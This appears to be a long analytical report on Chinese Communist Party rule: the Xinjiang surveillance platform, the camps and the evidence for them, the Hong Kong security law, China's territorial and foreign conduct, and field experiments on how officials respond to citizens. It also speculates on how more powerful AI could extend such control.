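Other parts of the campaign have grown since the camps closed. Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025) summarises a study that the historian Rian Thum wrote for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Thum found that officials placed close to 3 million people in jobs under labour-transfer programmes in 2023. He calls the programmes forced labour, though Beijing describes them as poverty relief. Some workers probably wanted the wages, but it is hard to refuse an official who can have you detained. The state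 also keeps building boarding schools and aims to enrol every middle-school pupil from the Turkic minorities in them. Police checkpoints, however, have become less common.

In August 2026, the New York rights group Human Rights Watch (2026) described the crackdown as still severe. China had already passed a law on "ethnic unity and progress", which the group says made existing policies against minority rights permanent.

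### How the Integrated Joint Operations Platform worked

The police ran much of the campaign through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database and alert system built by a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officials used with the platform and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it. It published the findings in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

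The platform linked each person's records to a national identity number. It collected data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials entered other details by hand, including blood type, height to the centimetre, car colour, bank account and religious practice.

It then flagged people for things that were mostly legal:

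- using more electricity than normal
- turning off a phone for long periods, or using one registered to somebody else
- leaving the home district without permission, or staying abroad "too long"
- using any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp
- avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours
- being related to someone with a new phone number

Suppose a woman in Kashgar buys a welding machine and her electricity use jumps. The platform sends an "investigative mission" to a local official's phone. He visits her and picks an explanation from a menu that includes building work, new appliances, tools with "no reasonable domestic use" and no explanation. He may search her phone before he records whether the police should investigate further. If they do, her relatives can also come under suspicion, because the platform flags people for their connections. Her identity card and theirs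 may set off alarms at checkpoints.

One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones abroad came with it, and she sent him the receipt the police asked for. Soon afterwards they took him to a camp.

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform consisted of simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". Its researchers couldn't see inside the central system, which may have been more sophisticated than the app. In the ICIJ report James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese military documents, described the platform as a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgement. But the parts Human Rights Watch could see needed little AI and a lot of human work. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families, and from 2016 they made officials stay in Muslim homes. The app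 scored its users on how well they completed their tasks, and one official said his colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

According to Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), a translation of a secret police report from ICIJ's leaked documents, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminals. They put 2,096 under surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508, often because the person had moved, had died or was using another name. They may have cleared the remaining 419, fewer than 2% of those flagged.

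Even a very accurate system would have needed much better checking than this. Suppose 1,000 of southern Xinjiang's 9 million Uyghurs were planning violence, and software flagged 99% of them and 1% of everybody else. It would flag 990 people who were planning violence and about 90,000 who were not. The visits could have separated the two groups, but the officials making them had more to fear from releasing a guilty person than from detaining an innocent one.

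Local officials still made a large difference. Hotan prefecture sent 75% of its flagged people to the camps that week, while Kizilsu sent 28%, although both used the same platform and answered to the same regional leaders.

### How good is the evidence?

Beijing keeps independent investigators out of Xinjiang, so researchers have had to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence.

The leaked files are the most detailed evidence. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a manual for running the camps and four police bulletins as the China Cables. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, judged that they matched genuine ones in every respect, while the Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication". The same month the New York Times reported on the Xinjiang Papers, more than 400 pages that include speeches from 2014 in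 which Xi demanded "absolutely no mercy" towards terrorists and separatists. The papers don't contain an order from Xi to build the camps.

A hacker took the Xinjiang Police Files from police computers in two counties. Zenz (2022) authenticated them in *The Xinjiang Police Files* using photo metadata and comparisons with earlier leaks. Beijing dismisses his research because he works for an anti-communist foundation in Washington. But he shared the files with 14 news organisations, and a set of files this large and consistent would be very hard to fake. Their main limitation is that they cover only two counties, which may not represent the region.

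Satellite images provide evidence of detention that doesn't rely on anyone's testimony. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found 380 suspected detention sites, according to The China Project's *380 detention camps identified in Xinjiang, showing continued mass incarceration* (2020). At least 61 had grown in the year to July 2020, while around 70 had lost fences or walls. An image of a prison doesn't show how many people are inside, but lights at night give some idea of whether it is in use. RAND's *China's Disappeared Uyghurs* reports that sites that grew brighter tended to look like prisons, while those that dimmed tended to be lower-security camps. This supports the view that the state moved from short-term internment to long sentences.

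Official statistics are especially useful because the government had no reason to exaggerate them. Carrdus and Irwin (2024), in *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned*, added up figures from the regional prosecutors' annual reports and found 578,645 criminal prosecutions from 2017 to 2022. Of the people sentenced in 2017, 87% received at least five years. The courts stopped publishing sentence lengths after Human Rights Watch drew attention to that figure. Official data also show that Xinjiang's birth rate fell by about half, from 16 per thousand people in 2017 to 8 in 2019.

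Testimony can describe details that statistics leave out, such as what guards did in the cells. But witnesses who got out of China are not a random sample, and their relatives at home may suffer if they speak. Yalkun Uluyol, who now works for Human Rights Watch, told SBS News in *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) that nearly 30 members of his extended family had been in camps or prisons. His father disappeared in 2018. Families also keep quiet about releases. One person asked the Xinjiang Victims Database to publish an entry about a relative, then threatened it over the entry after the relative was freed. Lists of known prisoners may therefore include many who have gone home.

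### How many people?

Estimates of the number detained differ partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Number | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People interned by about 2019 (Zenz) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Leaked lists from several townships | A few places stand for the whole region |
| Convictions, 2017–22 (Carrdus and Irwin) | about 578,500 | Prosecutors' reports | Includes ordinary crimes |
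| Southern Uyghurs still in prison, 2026 (Xinjiang Victims Database) | about 170,000 | Local imprisonment rates and typical sentences | Omits northern Xinjiang and recent sentences |
| Places in prisons and detention centres, 2026 (Financial Times) | about 627,000 | Satellite images and documents | Some places may be empty |

The police spreadsheets can be used to check estimates of the peak number of detainees. In Konasheher, a county near Kashgar, more than 12% of adults were in some form of detention in 2018. If the same share of all 7.7 million Uyghur adults had been detained, the total would have been about 930,000. This figure could be too high because detention rates were probably higher around Kashgar than in the north, but it covers only one year and leaves out Kazakhs and others. A peak of around a million is therefore plausible, and the number of people detained at some point was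 higher.

The current number of prisoners is less certain. Campaign for Uyghurs' *New Research Exposes China's Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy* cites the Financial Times figure as evidence that the repression has changed form without ending. Carrdus and Irwin argued in 2024 that new prisoners had probably replaced those released. But prosecutors brought only 37,819 cases in 2022, about a third of the average for the previous five years. Even if every case led to the average documented sentence of 8.5 years, that rate would sustain a prison population of only about 320,000. A total of several hundred thousand seems likely for 2026, and it is probably falling as the sentences from 2017 and 2018 end. However, some prisoners have received new sentences for offences in prison, such as praying in secret.

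### Training, crimes against humanity or genocide

Beijing defends its policy as a response to terrorist attacks, which did happen. In its reply to the China Cables, the Chinese embassy in London said that terrorists had killed thousands of innocent people in Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016. It said the centres had prevented any attack in the following three years by teaching Mandarin, law and job skills, and that trainees could go home regularly. Officials also point to rising incomes and tourism. The violence does seem to have largely stopped, though the state controls the news from Xinjiang. But the centres' double-locked doors contradict the claim that trainees could go home regularly. The government also said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. Even if all of them were guilty, it had interned perhaps 75 times as many people.

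The UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, asked for unrestricted access to Xinjiang in 2018 and never received it. Her office published its assessment on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended (Sewell, 2022, *New UN Report Details 'Credible' Reports of Torture, Forced Sterilization, Internment*). The assessment found "serious human rights violations" and concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, which in law are acts such as imprisonment, torture and persecution committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the assessment.

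Genocide is harder to prove. The 1948 convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. Nobody has produced evidence of mass killing in Xinjiang, but the convention also covers preventing births and forcibly transferring children. The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, found in 2021 that forced birth control and sterilisation amounted to genocide, and the American government has also called China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (2021) said more cautiously that China "may be committing genocide", and Bachelet's office did not conclude that genocide had occurred.

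Officials set out to reduce Uyghur births. Beijing says births fell because it began enforcing family-planning limits it had previously applied loosely to minorities, and because women were marrying later. To rule on genocide, a judge would have to decide whether officials wanted fewer Uyghurs or wanted the Uyghurs to disappear as a people. Courts have generally read "destroy" in the Genocide Convention as physical or biological destruction, because its drafters left out cultural destruction. The case for crimes against humanity is much stronger. An international court is unlikely to rule on either charge because China has not accepted the necessary jurisdiction.

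### Why did the Party do it?

Fear partly explains the campaign. Zenz told El País, in *Secret police files on China's repression in Xinjiang* (2022), that Xi's "fear and paranoia" about Uyghur resistance lay behind it. The leaders feared much more than violence. In a secret speech in Urumqi in June 2018, Zhao Kezhi, then minister of public security, said that two million people had been influenced by separatist, pan-Islamist or pan-Turkist thinking, and that more than two million in the south had been severely influenced by religious extremism. The groups probably overlapped. He did not accuse either of violent acts, which puts his reasoning close to the logic of political security.

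The prison sentences show that the danger the government saw had little to do with terrorism. Ezizgul Memet studied the Koran with her mother for three days in 1976, when she was five or six. In 2017 a court gave her ten years in prison for it. A government that feared only terrorist attacks would have left her alone, and it would have eased its controls once the attacks stopped.

The policies that outlasted the camps look more like an attempt to change the Uyghurs permanently. Uluyol says that schools moved from teaching in Uyghur to teaching in both Uyghur and Chinese, and then to Chinese. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, mostly because the police had detained the parents. Zenz reports a plan to settle 300,000 Han people in Uyghur areas. Officials say that Mandarin helps people find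 good jobs, which is true. Canada, Australia and the United States also took indigenous children from their families for generations to assimilate them. Survivors there eventually sued, campaigned and won official apologies, but Uyghur parents who campaigned in Xinjiang would probably go to prison.

Local officials may also have gone further than Beijing intended, as many did in the Great Leap. Human Rights Watch quotes an official instruction that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the difference between Hotan and Kizilsu suggests that prefectures interpreted such orders differently. But the Xinjiang Papers show that the Party prosecuted Wang Yongzhi, the Party chief of Yarkand county, after he quietly released more than 7,000 detainees. Beijing also knew about the overcrowding. In his speech Zhao praised the re-education work, promised money for more detention centres,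 and said Xi had ordered more staff and capacity.

The best explanation combines all three. Xi and his colleagues feared a separate Uyghur identity and decided to weaken it. They then put officials under so much pressure that it was safer for them to detain a harmless person than to miss a dangerous one.

### The same campaign with stronger AI

If the Party mainly feared attacks, better AI could have spared most of the people the Party interned, because a system that could reliably tell a bomber from a man who had turned off his phone would have flagged very few people. If the Party was looking for beliefs, better AI could have led it to detain fewer people by mistake but perhaps more in total. The platform had to guess at piety from clues such as donations to mosques, whereas a more capable system could use a person's messages and calls to estimate quite accurately whether they prayed at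 home or wanted independence. Dissidents anywhere in China would face the same risk if the leaders decided that private disloyalty was dangerous.

Powerful AI would make assimilation cheaper and less visible. Chen said in June 2018 that security in Xinjiang would become more "invisible", with the police still ready to act at once. Camps are expensive, and foreign analysts can photograph them from space. With powerful AI, the Party could instead let Uyghurs live at home while software recorded which language they spoke to their children. With a decisive advantage, it could also ignore the foreign import bans and sanctions that put at least some pressure on it today.

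An AI that audited each case might have caught the worst local abuses, if the leaders had used it to look for them. It would also have detected Wang's releases immediately. Much of the leniency in Xinjiang depended on officials who were tired, careless or kind, and AI could replace most of them.

### Would it happen to everyone else?

Uyghurs are less than 1% of China's population. They live on a sensitive border and differ from the majority in language and religion, and some had carried out attacks before the mass internment began. The Party depends far more on the Han, and most officials have Han parents, neighbours and children. Family ties and national feeling might protect the Han even if the Party no longer needed their work. The internments in Xinjiang therefore don't prove that an unchallenged Party would intern ordinary people in Shandong, let alone in Brazil.

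Other minorities have more reason to worry. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) describes harsh forced assimilation of Tibetans, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project cites a RAND study of night-time lighting that found growing activity at Tibetan prisons. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a review of more than 300,000 procurement records on digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Inner Mongolia had no terrorist campaign to explain such controls. In 2020 the authorities there replaced Mongolian with Chinese in several school subjects and punished parents who kept their children at home in protest.

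Han people have not always been safe either. In 1999 the Party banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement with millions of mostly Han followers, after about 10,000 of them gathered silently outside the leaders' compound in Beijing. Over the following years the police sent many thousands of followers to labour camps without trial. Most could get out by signing a statement that they had given up their beliefs. A false statement is more likely to fool a tired official than a machine that keeps monitoring the person after release.

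## Hong Kong and the record abroad

The Party had made few promises about Xinjiang that a foreign government could hold it to, but it had signed a treaty on Hong Kong. Britain took the territory from the Qing empire in three stages between 1842 and 1898. In 1997 it handed back a rich city of about 6.5 million people, on terms that were supposed to last until 2047.

### What Beijing promised

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration in December 1984. In the text on the Hong Kong government's website, *The Joint Declaration*, Beijing promises the city "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except defence and foreign affairs. Hong Kong would keep its own laws, currency and courts, and its residents their freedoms of speech, the press, assembly and association. The local government would be responsible for public order. All this would "remain unchanged for 50 years". An annex adds that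 the legislature would be elected and the executive would be accountable to it. Beijing would appoint the head of the local government, the chief executive, after elections or consultations in the city.

The treaty did not promise full democracy, but China's legislature made it a goal in the Basic Law, the constitution it passed for Hong Kong in 1990. As a Hong Kong government leaflet (2018) explains, the "ultimate aim" is for all voters to elect the chief executive and every legislator, but the Basic Law sets no date for this. Article 23 required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession, sedition and subversion. Article 158 gave a committee of China's legislature the final power to interpret the Basic Law, so Beijing would decide any dispute about the promised elections.

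For more than a decade Beijing mostly let Hong Kong run itself. When about half a million people marched against a security bill in 2003, the local government withdrew it. In 2012 it shelved plans for patriotic education after more protests. Every June tens of thousands of people held a candlelight vigil for the people killed in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, which would have been impossible anywhere else in China.

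### The protests and the laws that followed

In August 2014 Beijing ruled that all voters could choose the chief executive in 2017, but only from two or three candidates, each backed by more than half of a nominating committee dominated by Beijing's allies. Protesters blocked main roads for 79 days, and the following year opposition legislators voted the plan down. That left the old system, in which the committee alone chose the chief executive. Some moderates thought the opposition should have accepted a flawed election, since even approved candidates would have had to compete for votes.

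The 2019 protests began over a bill that would have let Hong Kong send suspects to mainland courts. Organisers counted two million people at one march in June, and police counted 338,000. The government withdrew the bill in September, but by then the protesters also wanted an inquiry into police violence and universal suffrage. Some of them threw petrol bombs, wrecked train stations and beat people who disagreed with them, and one set a man on fire. That November, in district elections with a record turnout of 71%, pro-democracy candidates won about 57% of the vote and more than four fifths of the seats.

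On 30 June 2020 China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without going through the city's own legislature. Residents first saw the text when it took effect that night. The law created the crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. The chief executive chooses which judges may hear these cases, and Beijing's security office in the city can take over some cases.

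In March 2021 Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. The legislature grew from 70 to 90 seats, but ordinary voters now directly elect only 20 members, down from 35, and a committee vets every candidate. Turnout fell from 58% in 2016 to 30% in the first election under the new rules. In March 2024 the legislature unanimously passed the security ordinance that Article 23 required, 11 days after the government introduced it.

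*Hong Kong* (2026), a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in February, reported that prosecutors had charged 98 people under the 2020 law and won convictions against 78. 香港中通社's *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026) reports a wider count from the Ministry of State Security, with 394 arrests, 208 prosecutions and 180 convictions for all national security offences by early April. Those arrests amount to about one for every 19,000 residents, a tiny fraction of the rate in Xinjiang.

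But those convicted include much of the opposition's leadership. Forty-five of them had organised or run in an unofficial primary in 2020 that drew some 600,000 voters. The organisers hoped to win a majority in the legislature and reject the budget until the chief executive resigned. The Basic Law provides for that situation, but the court called the plan a conspiracy to commit subversion. After the arrests, opposition parties disbanded and the June vigils ended.

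Jimmy Lai's case has drawn the most attention abroad. Lai founded Apple Daily, a popular newspaper that supported the protests. It closed in June 2021 after the authorities froze its money and arrested its editors. In December 2025 three judges convicted Lai of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious material, and in February 2026 they sentenced him, at 78, to 20 years in prison. The government is now trying to seize more than HK$120 million of his assets. It argued that the seizure would cut off money for further crimes, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government’s bid to seize millions in assets* (2026). Lai's lawyer answered that it would simply punish him again. After a two-day hearing, the judges put off their ruling for up to six months, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026).

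Joshua Wong, who became famous as a teenage protest leader, was due to leave prison in January 2027. In November 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years for a second offence, colluding with foreign forces, after he pleaded guilty. ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026) reports that he had reposted other people's messages and called on foreign companies to consider ending business with the Hong Kong police. He appealed on 3 December.

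### Did Beijing break its promise?

The State Council Information Office argues that Beijing enforced the agreement. Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security laws that Article 23 required. Protesters had stormed the legislature, and some wanted independence or asked Washington for sanctions. Central governments everywhere make laws on national security, and Beijing had told Britain during the negotiations that it would have to intervene if events in Hong Kong endangered the country's fundamental interests. The office adds that calm has been good for business. The city's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and companies raised more money from new listings there than anywhere else.

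Much of this is reasonable. The treaty gave Hong Kong autonomy within China but no right to secede, and democracies also act against secession. Spain suspended Catalonia's self-government in 2017 after an illegal independence referendum. But Spain held a new regional election within two months, and the separatist parties won it and governed again, whereas Beijing made sure that its opponents could not win another election.

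Beijing's case is weakest on speech. Police had already arrested thousands of people for rioting, arson and assault under the city's ordinary laws. The best-known security cases are about newspaper articles, a primary election and appeals to foreigners, which Hong Kong people had thought the Joint Declaration protected. In that treaty, both governments agree to implement what they have declared, and they describe the declaration as "equally binding". This contradicts a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman's claim in 2017 that it was a historical document with no practical significance. Britain declared China in continuing breach of the treaty in 2021, but the treaty named no court that could hear a complaint.

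Beijing could fairly claim a right to some kind of security law, but it broke its promise on speech and the press 27 years before that promise was due to expire. It kept elections formally in place but made its promise about them empty. The unrest of 2019 was not the only reason, since Beijing had already published a white paper in June 2014, months before protesters first blocked roads, that described Hong Kong's autonomy as only what the central government chose to delegate. Jamestown's *White Paper Increases Securitization of Hong Kong* (2026) counts it as the first of three such papers under Xi.

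Beijing did keep most of the economic terms. Hong Kong still has its own freely convertible currency, low taxes, open capital markets and common-law courts that foreign companies trust with their contracts. China's own firms and officials benefit from all of these.

### Wars, borders and reefs

China last fought a large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam for about a month and both sides lost many thousands of soldiers. Fighting on that border continued through the 1980s. Since then, China's deadliest known clash with another state has been a brawl with clubs and stones in the Himalayas in 2020, which killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. Over the same decades, the United States invaded Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq. China's record counts against the view that the Party would use a decisive advantage for conquest.

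In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Taylor Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and had usually been willing to accept less than half of the disputed land. He thinks its leaders compromised mainly when they faced trouble at home. After the Tibetan uprising of 1959, for instance, they needed quiet borders and neighbours who would not shelter rebels, so they settled with Burma and Nepal. They never offered such compromises over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau. In later work, Fravel found that China tended to use force when it thought its hold on a claim was weakening.

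A decisive advantage would remove both pressures. A Party that felt safe at home would no longer need to give up land in return for its neighbours' help, but it would have no reason to attack out of fear that its position was weakening.

China has been much less accommodating at sea. From 2013 it built about 13 square kilometres of artificial islands on seven reefs in the South China Sea. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China had no intention of militarising them. Within three years it had put missiles there, which Beijing called necessary defences. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. Beijing refused to take part and called the ruling void. The Party is not alone in defying international judges, since the United States rejected a 1986 ruling in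 favour of Nicaragua. But Chinese coast guard crews have kept ramming Philippine boats and firing water cannon at them in waters that the tribunal placed within the Philippines' economic zone.

### Punishing critics abroad

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the following months China put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine and blocked much of Australia's coal, beef and lobster. That November the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, including hostile coverage in the Australian media and public funding for a critical research institute. Australia did not back down, and many exporters found other customers. China never stopped buying Australian iron ore, which its steel mills needed. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

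Norway conceded more. In 2010 the Nobel committee, which the Norwegian government does not control, awarded the peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese writer. Beijing froze relations for six years, until Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. The United States uses sanctions and tariffs far more often than China does, and for a wider range of purposes. But China stands out for how often it punishes a whole country for what a newspaper, a university or a prize committee did.

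The Party also pursues individuals. In 2015 Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who published gossip about Chinese leaders, disappeared from his holiday flat in Thailand and reappeared in Chinese custody. A Chinese court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Since 2023 the Hong Kong police have offered rewards for more than 30 activists who live abroad. In 2025 they charged the father of one activist, Anna Kwok, for trying to cash in an insurance policy in her name. The State Council Information Office calls the wanted notices "fairly rational and restrained", and argues that many countries' security laws also apply abroad. Freedom House, an American research group, recorded physical attacks, abductions and deportations of exiles worldwide between 2014 and 2024, and attributes about a fifth of them to China.

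### Taiwan in late 2026

On 12 November 2026 Xi said that unification with Taiwan would certainly happen and did not mention force. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026) reports that he again offered the island "one country, two systems", the formula Beijing used for Hong Kong, and that no major Taiwanese party supports it. Since 2020, even Taiwanese who favour closer ties with China have found it hard to argue that the offer would protect them.

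Earlier that month China had held a large naval exercise without announcing it. A Taiwanese security official said China had at one point massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels, some practising attacks on Taiwanese cities, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official compared the exercise to a bank robber who keeps his gun in his coat pocket, so that the teller sees it but nobody sets off the alarm. Beijing described its aircraft carrier's part in the exercise as routine training.

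Pressure in the air has been less consistent. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counts 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan that month, the highest figure of the year but well below 402 in November 2025 and 420 in November 2024. On 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections, its defence ministry detected no flights. Chinese planners apparently adjust the pressure to the political calendar, and may have learned that threats just before a vote tend to help the candidates they dislike.

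### Restraint from preference or from weakness

In several places China's conduct hardened as its power grew. Its aircraft rarely crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait in the two decades before 2020, but crossed it 137 times in November 2026 alone. In the 1990s China lacked the dredgers and coast guard it later used in the South China Sea. Hong Kong's economy was equal to about 18% of the mainland's in 1997 and under 3% by 2020, so Beijing had much less to lose by alarming the city's bankers. Each case has another possible cause, such as Beijing's distrust of Taiwan's president or the 2019 riots in Hong Kong, but China's conduct hardened in all three.

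China's settled land borders are the best evidence of real restraint. In 2002 it accepted about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it claimed from Tajikistan, although its economy was more than a thousand times larger than Tajikistan's. It had practical reasons to compromise, since it wanted help against Uyghur separatists and Russia had troops in Tajikistan. But Beijing has not reopened the agreement, even though China has since become far stronger and Russia has become dependent on its trade.

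Bhutan, which has fewer than 800,000 people and no treaty defining its border with China, has fared worse. Robert Barnett, a historian of Tibet, has identified 22 villages and smaller settlements that China has built on land Bhutan regards as its own. The Party seems to respect most of the borders it has settled by treaty and to press its claims where a border is still unsettled. It may do this because it believes in settled law, or just because reopening one treaty would frighten all 14 of its land neighbours.

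Restraint can also fade when strong rivals disappear. After the Soviet Union fell, the United States had no equal, and it used force abroad more often than it had in the decade before. Each intervention looked manageable, and many looked justified. A Chinese government with good intentions could do the same if it had no strong rivals.

### Could anyone rely on a Party promise about AI?

If Beijing offered other countries a tenth of the income from its AI and a vote on how to use the most powerful systems, Hong Kong's experience suggests that the promise of income would be more believable. In Hong Kong, Beijing kept the terms that cost it little or made it money, and it might consider a tenth of an enormous income a small expense. A vote matters only when the voters disagree with Beijing, and Beijing took back that kind of power in Hong Kong once people used it.

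Hong Kong also had some protection that these countries might lack. Until 2020 Beijing had to consider foreign investors, American trade privileges and Taiwanese opinion, and it still imposed the law. With a decisive advantage it could ignore all of them. Any government in that position would have the same trouble making a believable promise, even if it were sincere. Other countries would therefore need guarantees before Beijing gained the advantage, such as the right to inspect the AI's instructions, or a design that refuses certain orders unless several governments approve. Beijing would have to accept the kind of outside judge it rejected in 2016, this time for its most important technology.

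The Party's control at home predicts its control abroad most clearly in places it considers its own. Hong Kong now has vetted candidates and political prisoners, as the mainland does, and Taiwan would probably be treated the same way or worse, because more of its people would resist. Control at home also predicts how the Party treats Chinese exiles and foreign critics. It predicts much less about the rest of life in other countries. Beijing has never tried to tell Norwegians how to run their schools or whom to elect, and its list of complaints to Australia was almost entirely about China.

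Even this narrower control has been patchy so far because officials have limited attention. They can punish one prize committee or one publisher, but they can't read everything written about China in every language. A capable AI could, and it could also match each author to a visa application, a research grant or a relative in China. A graduate student in Toronto might then decide it was safer not to write about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, even if no official in Beijing knew who she was.

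## Experiments and surveys on whether the Party answers to the public

Officials in mainland Chinese towns spend much of their time answering complaints about heating, potholes and unpaid wages. Political scientists use the term "responsiveness" for how far officials change what they do in answer to citizens' demands. Researchers have tested it with randomised experiments, which are rare in the study of the Party.

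### How complaints reach officials

The oldest channel is the petition. Anyone may take a grievance to a "letters and visits" office and ask higher officials to overrule lower ones. Yu Jianrong, a Chinese sociologist who surveyed petitioners in Beijing in 2004, found that only about two in a thousand had got their problem solved. For years, local governments were marked down in performance reviews when their residents petitioned in Beijing, so some sent men to bring the petitioners back.

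City hotlines work better for small problems. Beijing's receives more than 20 million calls a year. Since 2019 the city has ranked its districts and neighbourhoods by how quickly they respond and how many callers say they are satisfied. This gives neighbourhood chiefs a strong reason to fix problems such as a broken lift, and some reason to ask callers for good ratings.

The Party also consults the public before making decisions. In 2006 the legislature received more than 190,000 comments on a draft labour law, and in 2025 an online consultation on the next five-year plan drew more than three million. Leaders learn what people want from these consultations, but nobody can make them act on it. They also read internal reports in which journalists at the state news agency describe scandals and disasters that the journalists are not allowed to write about publicly.

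Sun Liping, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, estimated that China had 180,000 protests and other "mass incidents" in 2010. Some scholars think the government tolerates small, isolated protests because it learns from them who is unhappy and about what. Officials often meet some of the demands and punish the organisers, as they did when laid-off workers protested in Liaoyang.

### Letters from invented citizens

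*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) describes an experiment on 2,103 county governments. The researchers posted a letter on each county's website from an invented man asking for help. He wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son had school fees to pay, and the neighbourhood committee had told him he did not qualify for the minimum living allowance. The researchers randomly added one of three extra messages to most of the letters.

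| What the letter added | Letters | Received a reply | Received a reply that anyone could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32% | 21% |
| Others nearby have the same problem, and "we'll try to figure out what we can do together" | 525 | 42% | 32% |
| He will have to report the matter to higher officials | 531 | 40% | 26% |
| He is a long-standing, loyal Party member | 528 | 36% | 25% |

The hint about acting together had the largest effect, though it was so mild that most people who commented on the design expected it to have none. Officials also tended to answer it in public, where the man's neighbours could see that the county was paying attention. They also answered the threat to complain to their superiors more often than the plain letter, but were no more likely to make those answers public.

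Claiming loyalty to the Party seemed to help least, and that result could be due to chance. But the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to almost ten points.

Even with the most effective message, 58% of letters got no answer. Many of the answers also contained little information. Only about one in six of the plain letters got full information on how to apply, while others got a phone number or a complaint that the writer had left out his address. Because the family did not exist, the experiment can't show whether a real one would have received the money.

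City governments did somewhat better. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, analysed 1,225 letters they sent to "mayor's mailboxes" in 2012 and 2013, asking about benefits, the minimum wage, business taxes and how to start a company. They received a useful answer to 43%. In similar studies elsewhere, American state legislators answered 42% of letters about unemployment, Italian bureaucrats 33% of requests, and American election officials 78%. This comparison makes China look better than it should, because a Chinese mayor's office has a large bureaucracy and an American state legislator has a few assistants.

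Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023), in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, made a fairer comparison by asking mayors' offices in more than 6,000 cities across the three countries how to start a business. Chinese and German cities answered 36 to 37% of the time, and American cities 22%. On routine questions, Chinese officials are about as helpful as officials in democracies.

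Officials do not help everyone equally. In their first round of letters, Distelhorst and Hou signed some with Muslim names, and officials were 33% less likely to help those writers. The researchers found almost no difference between migrant workers (46.2%) and recent graduates (45.2%). Cities with a history of more strikes gave more useful answers, as did cities that depended less on farming. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, richer city governments did no better than poorer ones.

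Answering a letter takes an official little effort, but enforcing pollution limits takes more. A 2024 study by Mark Buntaine and colleagues tested whether complaints from the public improve enforcement. Whenever certain Chinese factories broke pollution limits, volunteers complained to the regulator, either privately or on social media. Public complaints cut later violations by about 60%, and private ones by much less. Adding "likes" and "shares" to the public complaints made regulators work harder. *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019) reports that when a non-governmental group publicly rated cities on whether they disclosed pollution information as Beijing required, those cities complied more within a year. Outsiders can therefore get Chinese officials to do real work, at least on problems that Beijing also wants solved.

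### What censors delete

Censors can't delete everything, so what they delete is a clue to what worries the authorities. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could delete them, then checked which had disappeared. They looked at 87 bursts of discussion in the first half of 2011.

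When a burst of posts concerned a protest, or another event that might bring people together, the share deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at quieter times. When it concerned government policy or ordinary news, the share was slightly lower than usual. Censors removed around 80% of posts about the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing over land in Fuzhou, whether the posts attacked or defended the government. They also removed posts about a false rumour that had sent crowds in Zhejiang to the shops for salt, which was said to protect against radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident. Harsh criticism of officials and policies usually stayed online, except for criticism of the censors.

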